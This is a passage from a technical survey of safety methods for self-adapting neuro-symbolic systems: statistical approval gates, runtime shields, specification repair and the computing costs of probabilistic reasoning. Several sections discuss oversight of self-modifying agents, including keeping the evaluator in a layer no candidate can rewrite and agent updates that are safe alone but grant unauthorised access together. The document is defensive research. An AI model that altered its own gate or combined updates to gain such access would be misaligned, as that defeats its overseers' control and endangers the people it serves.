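Confirmation clearly helped here, but spreading the budget over the run made no visible difference. With a stricter tolerance of 0.0001, even quick screening made no mistakes and reached the same final score with about a third of the resources.

In a simulation with a mixture of helpful, useless and harmful changes, between 0.15 and 0.20 per cent of runs had a wrong acceptance under the budget, compared with 3.35 to 3.95 per cent when each test had its own 5 per cent allowance. But nearly all the wrong acceptances it prevented were of useless changes, not harmful ones. When the available improvements were small, the gate accepted only about 0.3 of them per run with the budget, compared with 1.3 without it. *PACE* (2026), which controls the error of each decision separately, also found that a correction across rounds was so cautious that it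 sometimes missed the real improvement.

Wu and colleagues also tried the procedure on a network that sorts photographs into 100 categories. In the first round, a version trained with a lower learning rate was right on 3,941 test draws that the old network got wrong, and wrong on 954 that the old network got right. The gate accepted it. The next candidate had scored 0.4 points higher during development, but in 25,000 fresh comparisons it won 401 times and lost 405 times, so the gate rejected it. These results show that the procedure works in practice, but two attempts are too few to test a guarantee about long series of changes. Wu and colleagues now treat their earlier learning experiments as exploratory because several of the reported acceptances lack adequate statistical support.

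Newer methods reduce the amount of testing needed. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares all the candidates in a round with one shared set of scores for the current program and reuses results from earlier rounds. On six recorded series in which a language model rewrote its own instructions, the method needed 19.4 per cent of the possible scores on average and made no wrong decisions. An agent can also still improve under an error budget. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a coding agent with a gate that uses an error budget and several mechanisms for finding and repairing errors. On 52 software problems, the full set of mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another.

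### When conditions or standards shift

All these tests compare versions on a fixed set or distribution of tasks, and the error budget doesn't correct for shifts in that distribution. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse agents that change their instructions, code and tools while the language model stays fixed. They prove that guaranteed gains add up over a series of changes, minus an amount for each shift in the task distribution. After enough shifts, the guarantee may be worthless even if every approval was correct at the time.

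A change can also help with failed tasks and make the robot worse at tasks it already handles. Cai and colleagues put a lower bound on the overall gain:

gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)D

L is the contribution from previously failed tasks, Z is the current failure rate, and D is the average size of the changes on tasks that already worked. If the robot fails 10 per cent of its deliveries, a repair to those failures adds 3 percentage points to its overall success rate, and D is at most 2 points, the net gain is at least 3 − 0.9 × 2 = 1.2 points.

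This cautious calculation counts every permitted change on successful tasks as a possible loss, so the gate can't confirm further improvement once the robot's success rate reaches a ceiling. With D still limited to 2 points and a total measurement error of 1 point, that ceiling is about 97 per cent. Measuring each candidate's losses directly raises it, but confirming ever smaller gains can take more and more data.

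Some gates approve any new version that is not much worse than the last. If each change is allowed to lower performance by one percentage point, 20 changes can lower it by 20 points. Wu and colleagues note that researchers had already studied this problem in medical prediction models, under the name "bio-creep". Comparing each candidate with the original version as well as with its predecessor would reveal such a decline.

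### Keeping the reachable models bounded

A test score is also weaker evidence when the system can choose from more models. Suppose a robot classifies floors with a curve, and each update may make the curve more flexible. A flexible enough curve can fit ten labelled floors perfectly even if the labels are random, so a perfect score on those floors is no evidence that the robot will classify another floor correctly.

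The usual measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove that a system can learn reliably from a finite amount of data, whatever the distribution, if and only if the set of all models it could reach by changing itself has a bounded VC dimension.

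The limit on flexibility has to apply to the union of all the model families a system can move between, not only to each update. A family that contains a single model has no flexibility, but a system that can move between infinitely many such families may be able to fit anything. Combining several kinds of change can also enlarge the union, even when each kind has its own limit.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose a gate with two conditions. The new model must belong to a collection whose flexibility K the engineers fixed in advance, and its validation error must fall by at least 2ε + τ. Here τ is the required improvement, and ε allows for the difference between measured and true error. Up to a constant factor,

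ε ≈ √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of validation examples and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. Each accepted change then lowers the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 12 per cent, the best model in the collection reaches 2 per cent, and τ is one percentage point, the gate can accept at most ten changes. But the data requirements are large. Ignoring the constant factor, a flexibility of 10 and a δ of 5 per cent require about 130,000 examples for an ε of one percentage point.

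Large neural networks often perform much better than such worst-case bounds suggest, as Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge. Exceeding the limit therefore removes this kind of guarantee, but the robot won't necessarily fail. The guarantee also assumes independent examples from one unchanging distribution.

The gate, like the scoring code in RHO's program search, has to be kept where the system can't alter it. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the confirmation data and the budget records in a protected layer that no candidate can rewrite. Wang, Dorchen and Jin would allow changes to the gate only if they preserve the same limit, but they don't claim to have solved the problem of who checks those changes.

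### What explicit rules add

Most of these results don't depend on whether a system uses neural networks, rules or both. But a neuro-symbolic design lets engineers use a stronger gate for some changes. If a solver checks the complete set of rules against the same specification after every change, each approved version satisfies the specification in the model, however many changes came before. The proof doesn't rely on a random sample, so there is no error budget to use up.

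Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, estimates how large this advantage could be. The paper compares gates that classify changes by measured features with gates that accept only changes proven safe. It assumes that the features of safe and unsafe changes partly overlap. In one setting, a gate may wrongly accept at most one proposal on average if given a million unsafe ones. Given a million safe proposals instead, the best possible classifier under this limit would accept about 87, while a verifier that can prove half of them safe would accept 500,000.

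However, Scrivens counts every safe change, including those that improve nothing. The paper's simplest verifier accepts only settings within a fixed distance of a controller that engineers have already verified, so it could approve countless small variations but never the large change that a new floor requires. The result also assumes continuous changes, such as adjustments to weights, so it may not apply when a system picks from a finite list of rules, where a classifier might learn to separate safe from unsafe changes exactly.

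Checking all the rules together matters because changes that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* with language-model agents that update their memory, instructions, skills and tools. In their introductory example, one update adds Bob to a group of authorised users, and another adds a bank account to the agent's memory. Members of the group may use any stored account, so Bob can now use this one, which neither update alone would have allowed.

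They tested pairs of updates that were each safe and useful, and found failures in all three test collections:

| Test collection | Safe updates combined | Combinations tested | Unsafe combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 2 | 157 | 22 (14.0%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 | 11 | 2 (18.2%) |
| Agent Security Bench | 2 | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) |
| AgentDojo (banking) | 3 | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
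| Agent Security Bench | 3 | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

In the groups of three, every pair was also safe, so testing all the pairs would not have revealed the problem. The results show that approving each update separately isn't enough, even without an attacker. The rates differ partly because the collections contain different kinds of tasks, and they don't predict how often a hospital robot would fail.

If the group, the account and the access rule were all explicit, a solver could find Bob's new permission as soon as the second update arrived, but someone would still have to specify that Bob must not have it. Engineers who recheck only the parts linked to a change would also need a link between the user list and the account list. Zhang and colleagues record such links and use a language model to suggest dangerous combinations, because the number of combinations grows too quickly to test them all.

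Proofs about the speed rule don't cover the meaning of "wet", which can drift each time the camera network is retrained. The network therefore still needs statistical evidence after each retraining.

Rule changes can also add up to a large departure from the system's original behavior, even when each one is proven to pass the gate's checks. Suppose the tunnel robot lowers its speed limit a little after every near miss. Each lower limit passes the stopping-distance check, but eventually the robot stops moving. The hospital could prevent this by having the gate also compare each new version's deliveries over a full week with those of the original robot.

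## Enforcing the rules while the system runs

After a change passes the approval gate, the robot still chooses an action several times a second, often with a network that nobody could verify completely. A shield checks each action and blocks or replaces any that could lead to a violation of the specification. The shield needs only the current situation and the proposed action, so it can stay in place when engineers retrain the network.

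In 2015, Roderick Bloem and others proposed shields for reactive systems, which respond continuously to their inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to systems that learn by trial and error.

### Building a shield

Engineers start with a specification and a model of the environment. The model can be coarse, but it must include everything that could really happen. A program then treats the two as a game in which the environment makes any move the model allows and the robot responds with an action. The robot loses if it ever violates the specification. Solving the game gives the winning region, the set of states from which the robot can avoid losing whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if every possible result lies in that region.

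Suppose the hospital robot must never run out of charge away from its dock. In each step it moves one corridor segment towards the dock, moves one segment away, or waits, and each action uses 1 unit of charge. The program can work backwards from the states in which the robot has already failed, which are those where it has no charge left and is not at the dock. With 1 unit of charge, the robot can reach the dock from at most 1 segment away, so it is bound to fail if it is 2 or more segments away. With 2 units, it is bound to fail from 3 or more segments away, and so on. The winning region therefore contains every state in which the units of charge at least equal the number of segments to the dock.

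At a charge of 5 and a distance of 4, the shield makes these decisions:

| Proposed action | Charge afterwards | Distance afterwards | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move away | 4 | 5 | Blocks it |
| Wait | 4 | 4 | Allows it |
| Move towards the dock | 4 | 3 | Allows it |

If the robot moved away, it would run normally for four more steps and then stop one segment short of the dock. A monitor that only checked whether the charge had reached zero would detect the problem too late.

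Alshiekh and colleagues describe a 100-litre water tank whose valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Up to 6 litres can flow in during that time, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. They also tested shields on robots in grid worlds, a simulated car and the submarine game Seaquest. Computing the shields for the grids, the car and the tank took two seconds or less. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded learners also learned faster in most of the tests.

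### When the model stops being true

Suppose the battery wears down until each step uses 2 units of charge. The robot now needs a charge of at least twice its distance, but the old shield still treats a charge of 5 at a distance of 4 as safe. If the robot heads straight home from there, it has 3 units left at a distance of 3 and 1 unit left at a distance of 2, where it stops. The robot violates the old rule only at that last point, when no action can help.

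The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues would offer even less protection. They guarantee safety only where the model is correct, so the game used to compute them counts as won as soon as the environment does something the model rules out. After the first step that used 2 units, such a shield would allow every action.

A shield for a self-adaptive system therefore has to adapt too. One method is to leave a number in the safety proof unspecified. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes shields that start with bounds on unknown quantities and tighten them as measurements come in, while the safety requirement stays fixed. For the battery, the rule would be that the charge must be at least k times the distance, where k is an upper bound on the charge used per step.

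Say a new battery holds 12 units, each step actually uses 1, and the engineers start with a cautious bound of k = 3. The shield then lets the robot go only two segments from the dock. If measurements justify lowering k to 2, it can go three segments, and with k = 1 it can go six. The robot is safe as long as k is never too low, but at first it can reach few of the wards. Marra and colleagues warn that overly restrictive constraints can degrade performance in this way. Wear is a harder problem because the energy used per step rises, so a bound that was correct in spring may be too low by autumn.

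Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, estimate hidden quantities such as friction while the system is running. Their model predicts the next state s′ from the current state s and action a:

s′ ≈ b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a)

The functions g come from earlier training and stay fixed. The system recalculates only the weights b from recent steps, so it can adapt to a more slippery floor without retraining a network. The shield then adds a safety margin based on past errors, using a statistical method called conformal prediction. With 99 past errors and an allowed failure probability of 5 per cent, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If the next error behaves like the earlier ones, it has at least a 95 per cent chance of staying within this margin.

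In simulated robot tasks, the method balanced reward and safety better than existing methods, including under conditions absent from training. But the safety analysis covers the average rate of violations over a long period, not each step. A rate of 1 per cent would still allow an average of 36 seconds of violations per hour.

### Repairing the specification

Some changes can't be captured by updating the parameters of the old model. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can rewrite its rules instead. Its specifications separate assumptions about the environment from guarantees about the system. When a monitor detects a violated assumption, the system pauses normal operation, and a program that learns logical rules weakens the assumption until it permits what just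 happened. A second program checks whether any controller can still meet the guarantees. If none can, the system weakens the guarantees as well. It then builds a new shield.

In Georgescu and colleagues' mine example, a pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, no action satisfies both rules, so the repaired specification requires pumping at high water only when there is no methane. Georgescu and colleagues also wanted the water to go down eventually. No controller can guarantee this if the methane never clears, so they had to add an assumption that it sometimes does.

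They trained each learner ten times and then tested it in a mine where the original assumption was false:

| Controller | Tests that met the repaired rules | Average reward | Steps with an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner without a shield | 0% | −672 | – |
| Learner with a fixed shield for both rules | 0% | −747 | 40% |
| Learner with the adaptive shield | 100% | −765 | 19% |
| Fixed controller built from the repaired rules | 100% | −1,018 | – |

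The learner earned somewhat less reward with the adaptive shield, but replacing the learner with a fixed controller reduced reward much more. But "success" here means meeting the repaired rules, so leaving high water in the mine while methane is present counts as success.

In their other test, which resembles the worn battery case, the submarine's oxygen in Seaquest begins to drain twice as fast once it reaches a certain level. The old shield failed in every test, while the adaptive shield met the repaired requirements in all of them. A shield built in advance from the correct oxygen model was equally safe. The learner's average reward was 225 in training and 59 in the changed game with the adaptive shield. Two methods that penalise violations during training instead of blocking actions also kept the submarine safe, but their caution limited their average rewards to 20 and 22.

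Georgescu and colleagues prove that a repair admits the observed event, that neither the assumptions nor the guarantees become stricter, and that some controller can meet the new specification. A repair that meets these conditions can still remove important requirements. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) points out that a trivial repair would drop every assumption and guarantee, which allows any behaviour. The repair method tries to weaken the specification as little as possible, and in Seaquest it kept the oxygen requirement and gave up only the requirement to reach some depths. But if the robot with the worn battery has 3 units of charge left at a distance of 3 from home, no shield can bring it back, so a repair that accepts this state has to weaken the guarantee.

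The hospital should therefore decide in advance which guarantees a repair may never weaken, and have a person approve any other weakening. The robot must also detect the wear early. With 10 units of charge left at a distance of 3 from home, it can still get back with 4 to spare. Even pausing for repairs uses charge, and a car on a motorway can't safely pause at all.

### Blocking, replacing, repairing and switching

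Shields also differ in how they prevent unsafe actions. A blocking shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A replacing shield substitutes a safe action only when the learner chooses an unsafe one, so it also works with an already trained network that can't use such a list. If the learner ranks several actions, the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the only learner to find the best route ranked three actions and was not penalized when the shield corrected its choice.

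Repairing means changing a command as little as possible. Suppose the robot has a new battery with 10 units left, is six segments from the dock, and plans to go five segments further. It can go only two further and still get back, so the shield could shorten the trip to two. This works well for speeds, because a slightly lower speed is nearly as good, but a robot that stops two-fifths of the way to a ward hasn't made its delivery.

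The shield can also temporarily hand control to a simpler program. Zheng and colleagues recommend this design, known as Simplex, in which a monitor watches a learned controller and switches to a verified safe one when necessary. The backup is easier to verify because it is simple, but it must take over while it can still bring the system to safety.

Replacing an action complicates training, because the learner proposes one action and the reward comes from another. Penalizing the unsafe proposal makes the learner less likely to repeat it but doesn't guarantee that it will stop. If the proposal is instead credited with the reward that the safe replacement earned, the learner has no incentive to stop. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that in both cases the shield has to stay on after training. If the hospital later removed the shield to save computing time, the robot might drive away from its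 dock with an almost empty battery, because in training that choice had always led to a safe trip home.

### Aegis

Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, use a simple backup controller in a method called Aegis. For a simulated quadcopter with tilt η and rotation speed ω, the shield calculates a safe command

κ = −0.48η − 1.29ω

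and compares it with the network's command c. If the two differ by more than 0.59, the quadcopter carries out κ instead of c.

To verify the formula, Aegis calculates the set of starting states from which the formula alone keeps the system safe. Any permitted starting state outside this set is a counterexample, and Aegis adjusts the formula until none are left. It chooses the threshold without a proof, by running simulations and looking for a value that causes no violations and few unnecessary interventions. The proof of the formula therefore doesn't cover the network and the formula working together, since the network may already have steered the quadcopter into a state from which the formula can't recover.

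Shi and colleagues tested Aegis on eight simulated systems, including pendulums, cars and a quadcopter, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps for each. They compared it with VRL, an earlier method that uses a more complicated formula to check whether the next state is safe. These are the averages over the eight systems:

| Shield | Runs with a violation | Interventions | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|
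| None | 79 of 1,000 | – | – |
| VRL | 0 | 473 | 2.76 s |
| Aegis | 0 | 313 | 1.28 s |
| Aegis with a random threshold | 117 of 1,000 | 642 | 3.99 s |

With a random threshold, the shield caused more violations than it prevented, even though its backup formula was verified. The safety of the complete shield therefore depends on a threshold found by simulation. For each system, a thousand runs without a violation give 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of runs fail under the simulated conditions.

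Although the shield intervened only about once in 16,000 steps, it raised the average time the systems took to settle into a steady state from 13.3 steps to 23.6, a surprisingly large effect. With the backup formula alone, they took 25.1 steps, so the network is still worth having.

Aegis also requires a safe region without holes or separate parts. A limit on speed or tilt meets this requirement, but a corridor with a pillar in the middle doesn't. The shield also doesn't adapt by itself. Building a new one took 112 seconds on average, so a robot whose brakes had changed might have to wait about two minutes, plus the time needed to measure the change.

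### SELP

A shield can also work on plans before a robot carries them out. In *SELP*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues apply one to a language model that plans routes for drones and tasks for a robot arm. Their system translates the user's instructions into a temporal logic formula, then turns that into an automaton, a diagram whose states show which instructions the plan has met so far.

Suppose the drone has to visit B before A. The language model gives "go to A" a probability of 0.75, "go to B" 0.19 and "go to D" 0.04. The automaton shows that no valid plan can begin with A, so the system sets its probability to zero and rescales the others. B now has a probability of 0.76 and D 0.16, and the model chooses again. Like the battery shield, this check blocks steps that lead to a dead end later, not only those that break a rule immediately.

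Wu, Xiong and colleagues tested the planner on 500 tasks of each kind, with one to five constraints per task:

| Planner | Safe drone plans | Planning time | Safe robot-arm plans | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 37.6% | 2.2 s | 30.8% | 4.1 s |
| Safety Chip (GPT-4 with a rule checker) | 84.4% | 28.1 s | 73.2% | 52.3 s |
| Exhaustive search | 84.6% | 140.7 s | 74.0% | 138.5 s |
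| SELP without blocking | 80.8% | 2.9 s | 69.6% | 3.5 s |
| SELP trained on the other kind of task | 86.6% | 4.8 s | 87.2% | 7.5 s |
| SELP | 95.2% | 6.4 s | 93.6% | 7.6 s |

A plan counts as safe if it follows all the instructions. Safety Chip also checks each step against a formula, but if a step violates it, Safety Chip explains the violation to GPT-4 and asks for a new step. This takes longer than removing the violating step from the model's options. Exhaustive search failed only when it ran out of time.

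SELP had an advantage because its planner had trained on tens of thousands of good plans for the same kind of task. When the planner had trained only on robot-arm tasks, SELP's lead over Safety Chip on drone tasks shrank to about two percentage points. Comparing the rows with and without blocking gives better evidence of the shield's effect. Blocking raised the share of safe plans by 14 percentage points for drones and 24 for the robot arm, while drone flights took about 8 per cent longer.

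All of SELP's drone plans visited every required place, but 4.8 per cent broke an instruction. Because the automaton enforces the formula exactly, the most likely explanation is that some formulas didn't match the instructions. The translator that turns instructions into formulas was right 98 per cent of the time on drone tasks. SELP also doesn't revise a plan while the drone is flying, so it can't respond to unexpected events.

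*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) uses a related method to block actions whose preconditions don't hold, such as going through a locked door without a badge. The method has to infer the current state of the world from images, so its checks also depend on perception.

### Wrong readings and probabilistic shields

Any shield can fail if it receives wrong information. Suppose the robot with the new battery is at a distance of 4 from home and has a charge of 4, but its gauge reads 5. The shield lets it wait, which leaves it with 3 units, too few to get home. The same thing happens when a camera network uses the symbol "person" for something else. Alshiekh and colleagues' Seaquest experiment couldn't reveal this problem because the shield received its information directly from the simulator, although the learner saw only the screen.

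Marra and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about perception and the environment may require probabilistic guarantees. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) is an early paper on shields for systems with random behaviour. A probabilistic shield calculates how likely the robot is to stay safe after each action and blocks any action for which that probability is below a chosen threshold.

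Suppose each step of the hospital robot costs 1 unit with a probability of 0.9 and 2 units with a probability of 0.1, independently of the other steps. At a charge of 5 and a distance of 4, the robot can afford one expensive step on its way home:

| Next action | Probability of getting home |
|---|---|
| Move towards the dock | 0.9⁴ + 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.95 |
| Wait, then head home | 0.9 × 0.9⁴ = 0.59 |
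| Move away | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the shield allows only the move towards the dock. A shield that allowed for the possibility that every step might use 2 units of charge would find no safe action here and would never have let the robot come this far. The less cautious shield gives the robot a longer range, but the risk adds up, as it does with an approval gate's errors. Over 20 such trips home, the robot has a 66 per cent chance of getting stranded at least once, so the hospital has to base its threshold on the number of trips the robot makes. Looking further ahead also takes more computation, as Marra and colleagues note.

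The result again depends on the model. A worn battery makes every step use more charge, so the amounts used at each step are no longer independent, and the true chance of getting home can be zero. Georgescu and colleagues mention an earlier adaptive shield that updates its probabilities from experience but keeps the same list of possible events. Such a shield could raise the probability it assigns to steps that use 2 units. If a damaged cell raised the use to 3 units, the shield could not represent that, because 3 is not on its list.

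## What the approach costs in computing and upkeep

Applying a rule takes almost no computation when the camera network gives it a single label, such as "wet", which tells the system to slow the robot down. Reasoning takes much more computation when the rules have to account for the network's uncertainty, because the system then has to add up the probabilities of all the situations in which a conclusion holds, and there can be a great many of them.

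### Weighted model counting

Suppose the hospital robot must go slowly if the floor is wet or a person is near. The network gives "wet" a probability of 0.3 and "person" 0.2, and the two are independent. The robot must go slowly in three cases: both are true (0.06), only the floor is wet (0.24), or only a person is near (0.14). The probability that it must go slowly is the sum of these, 0.44.

This calculation is called weighted model counting. A "model" here is an assignment of values to the symbols that makes a formula φ true. The weight of an assignment m is the product of the weights of its individual values, here probabilities, and the count adds up these products:

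WMC(φ) = Σ_{m ⊨ φ} Π_i w(m_i)

A set of n yes-or-no symbols has 2ⁿ possible assignments to consider, or more than a billion for 30 symbols. The number grows faster with digits, because each has ten possible values. Adding two four-digit numbers from pictures of their eight digits involves 10⁸ assignments.

Exact weighted model counting is #P-hard, as Marra and colleagues note, so no known method is fast for every set of rules. A counter has to account for every solution rather than stop at the first one, as a solver may. Even approximate counting is NP-hard, according to *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024).

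Many problems have a structure that makes them much easier, though. Children add long numbers column by column and carry a one where necessary. A program can use the same method to calculate the probability that two four-digit numbers add up to a given total. In each column, only ten pairs of digits fit the total for each possible carry, so the program has to consider at most 80 pairs instead of 10⁸ assignments.

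### Circuits

A compiler can look for such structure in advance and turn the rules into a circuit, a fixed arrangement of sums and products that reuses partial results. The circuit for the speed rule is

p = wet + (1 − wet) × person = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44

If no two terms of any sum in a circuit can both be true, and the factors of each product have no symbols in common, a single pass through the circuit gives the exact probability in time proportional to the circuit's size.

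Compilation is itself #P-hard, but the system has to do it only once for each set of rules. When the camera network returns new probabilities, the system puts them into the same circuit. If the system adapts by retraining the network, the circuit remains valid, but changing a rule can require a new compilation, even though rule changes are usually easier to inspect.

The circuit can also become too large. Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2024), in *KLay*, give the sizes of their circuits for adding two numbers:

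| Digits per number | Possible assignments | Circuit nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 776 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 12,660 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 1,015,867 |

These circuits have more nodes than there are assignments, so they evidently don't use the column-by-column method. At the same rate of growth, a circuit for four-digit numbers would need about 100 million nodes. The way engineers write a rule can therefore matter as much as their computer's speed.

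### Running circuits on graphics processors

Neural networks run fast on graphics processors, which perform the same operation on many numbers at once. But circuits have irregular connections, and in the largest ones that Maene and colleagues tested, fewer than one in a million possible connections existed. Researchers had concluded in 2020 that circuits were too sparse for graphics processors, and the usual software calculated nodes one at a time.

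KLay sorts the nodes into layers so that each layer depends only on the one before. Where a connection would skip a layer, KLay adds nodes that pass the value along unchanged. It also merges duplicate parts. The processor can then calculate a whole layer at once, and the result is still exact.

Maene and colleagues timed the circuit and the neural network separately on four tasks, which makes it possible to work out the circuit's share of each training step. In the table, the old method runs entirely on an ordinary processor and KLay entirely on a graphics processor:

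| Task | Circuit time, old method | Circuit time, KLay | Circuit's share, old method | Circuit's share, KLay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a small Sudoku | 17 ms | 0.46 ms | 95% | 47% |
| Path across a small grid | 46 ms | 0.49 ms | 99.6% | 59% |
| Sorting into nested categories | 127 ms | 1.03 ms | 99.6% | 84% |
| Path across a game map | 11,485 ms | 1.59 ms | 98% | 36% |

With the old method, the symbolic part took nearly all the computing time, and moving it to a graphics processor made it slower on every task. KLay also helps on machines without a graphics processor, where it needed 19 milliseconds for the game map while the neural network took 243.

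These times leave out compilation, and Marra and colleagues point out that faster evaluation doesn't remove the computation needed to build a large circuit. Other researchers have designed special chips for circuits, but Maene and colleagues object that moving the network's output between devices adds a delay that can cancel the gain. DeepLog, a framework from 2025, also runs its circuits on graphics processors.

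### Stopping early with certified bounds

A robot often needs to know only whether a probability is above some threshold. Suppose it must slow down if the chance that at least one of twelve hazards is present, such as a wet floor or a nearby person, exceeds 0.25. If the chance of a wet floor is 0.3, the combined chance must be at least 0.3, so the robot can slow down without considering the other hazards.

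*On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (Valentin, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a method called DPNL. DPNL fixes one symbol at a time and uses a procedure called an oracle to check whether the conclusion is already settled. If it is, DPNL skips the remaining combinations on that branch. A variant, ApproxDPNL, stops when its lower and upper bounds are close enough. Neither method has to build the full formula behind a circuit first, but the search can still take too long if the oracle rarely settles the conclusion early.

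Sampling is another option, particularly for training. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* describes a method that, under certain conditions, estimates how to adjust the network from a fixed number of sampled assignments. But each sample must satisfy the rules, and finding even one such assignment can be hard. Marra and colleagues add that rough estimates may be enough for training, while certifying a deployed system's decisions may require stronger guarantees and much more computation.

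### Three frameworks on the same tasks

Developers rarely write these methods themselves, so their costs depend on the framework they choose. Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, built four small tasks in three frameworks. DeepProbLog compiles logic programs into circuits, Scallop can limit itself to the most probable proofs, and DomiKnowS treats rules as constraints for an optimisation program. The table shows training time per example and total memory:

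| Task | DomiKnowS | DeepProbLog | Scallop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two digits | 37.7 ms, 574 MB | 5.8 ms, 740 MB | 6.5 ms, 581 MB |
| Matching people and places | 14.9 ms, 577 MB | 20.7 ms, 3,767 MB | 1.5 ms, 297 MB |
| Comparing lists of numbers | 77.5 ms, 1,039 MB | 5.5 ms, 1,588 MB | 0.9 ms, 345 MB |
| Answering a question about shapes | 81.0 ms, 1,413 MB | 755.1 ms, 1,346 MB | 13.2 ms, 768 MB |

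Scallop was usually the fastest and used the least memory. DeepProbLog needed almost 4 gigabytes of memory for a task with three people and three places. After training, it took 364 milliseconds to answer whether a picture showed a red shape above a blue circle, long enough for a robot moving at one metre per second to travel 36 centimetres. LEFT, which handles only questions about images, took 3 milliseconds.

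The speed ranking varies between studies and tasks. On addition, Sinha and colleagues found DeepProbLog slightly faster to train than Scallop. Maene and colleagues found Scallop more than four times as fast as DeepProbLog with one-digit numbers, but only about half as fast with two-digit numbers. Ferrante and colleagues note that no benchmark compares speed and results across the field, so a builder should time the candidates on the rules the robot will use.

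### Where structure saves energy

Explicit structure can also reduce the computation a system needs, because a network doesn't have to learn what the rules already contain. Evidence for this comes from *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), a Tufts University study that compared two kinds of robot learner on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a tower from one place to another, one piece at a time, without putting a larger piece on a smaller one.

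One learner was π0, a vision-language-action model that, like π0.5, turns images and instructions directly into movements. The researchers trained it further on 300 demonstrations, once to play the whole game and once to follow individual instructions from a planner. The neuro-symbolic system learned from 50 demonstrations of stacking. It derived a symbolic description of the possible moves, used a conventional planner to order them, and carried out each one with small neural networks.

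| | π0, whole game | π0, given a correct plan | Neuro-symbolic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training energy | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ | 0.85 MJ |
| Training time | 40 hours | 40 hours | 34 minutes |
| Success at a single move | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Success with three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Energy per three-block attempt | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ | 0.83 kJ |
| Success with four blocks | 0% | 0% | 78% |

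The neuro-symbolic system used about an eightieth as much energy in training as π0. In successful three-block games, it used 0.87 kilojoules per game, compared with 23 kilojoules for the better version of π0. It also completed the four-block game, which neither system had seen in training.

But the task suited the system unusually well. A few symbols describe every position, the rules never change, and all the work was done in a simulator. The researchers replaced the discs and rods with blocks and flat areas so that the robot would drop fewer pieces. People also labelled the steps in the demonstrations that the system used to derive its symbols.

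In the three-block game, the neuro-symbolic system's advantage seems to come mostly from handling single blocks more reliably, and the results don't show that planning was responsible. The game takes seven moves, and if each of π0's moves succeeds independently 87 per cent of the time, all seven succeed 38 per cent of the time, close to its actual 34 per cent. The same calculation gives 93 per cent for the neuro-symbolic system, which achieved 95. Symbolic structure may have helped make single moves more reliable, since each small network received only the positions of the objects relevant to its move. Duggan and colleagues attribute most of π0's failures to inaccurate movements, and π0 failed even when it had the correct plan.

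Some news reports turned the result into a claim that AI could use a hundred times less power. In *Beware of headlines touting impossible AI benefits, analysts warn* (2026), Matthias Scheutz, one of the Tufts researchers, agrees that these headlines were misleading because the experiment covered a special case. He rejects a critic's objection that someone still has to write all the rules, saying the system learned them from demonstrations.

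Using the large network only where it is needed gives a smaller but more broadly relevant saving. *SkipVLA* (Agrawal, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses a conventional motion planner to move a robot arm through free space and calls the large network only for grasping and placing. It reports the same success rate, tasks completed up to 2.5 times as fast, and more than 52 per cent less computing energy. The comparison is fairer than the one with the Towers of Hanoi because the same network does the grasping with and without the planner. However, the planner works with geometry, not logical rules, so the result is stronger evidence for dividing the work than for symbolic reasoning.

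Explicit structure can also reduce what language models cost to run. When a model controls a robot by calling one tool at a time, it usually has to run again after each result and reprocess the earlier ones. A program can check a result and retry a failed grasp without running the model again. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports that robot agents built on GPT-6 Astra used 65 per cent fewer tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, when they wrote such programs, with a 14 per cent higher success rate. A smaller model may also be enough. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, models only extracted the relevant facts from images, and a symbolic search did the planning. These systems completed between 90 and 99.5 per cent of simulated household tasks, and a small model with the search was more reliable than much larger models without it.

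### Keeping the rules up to date

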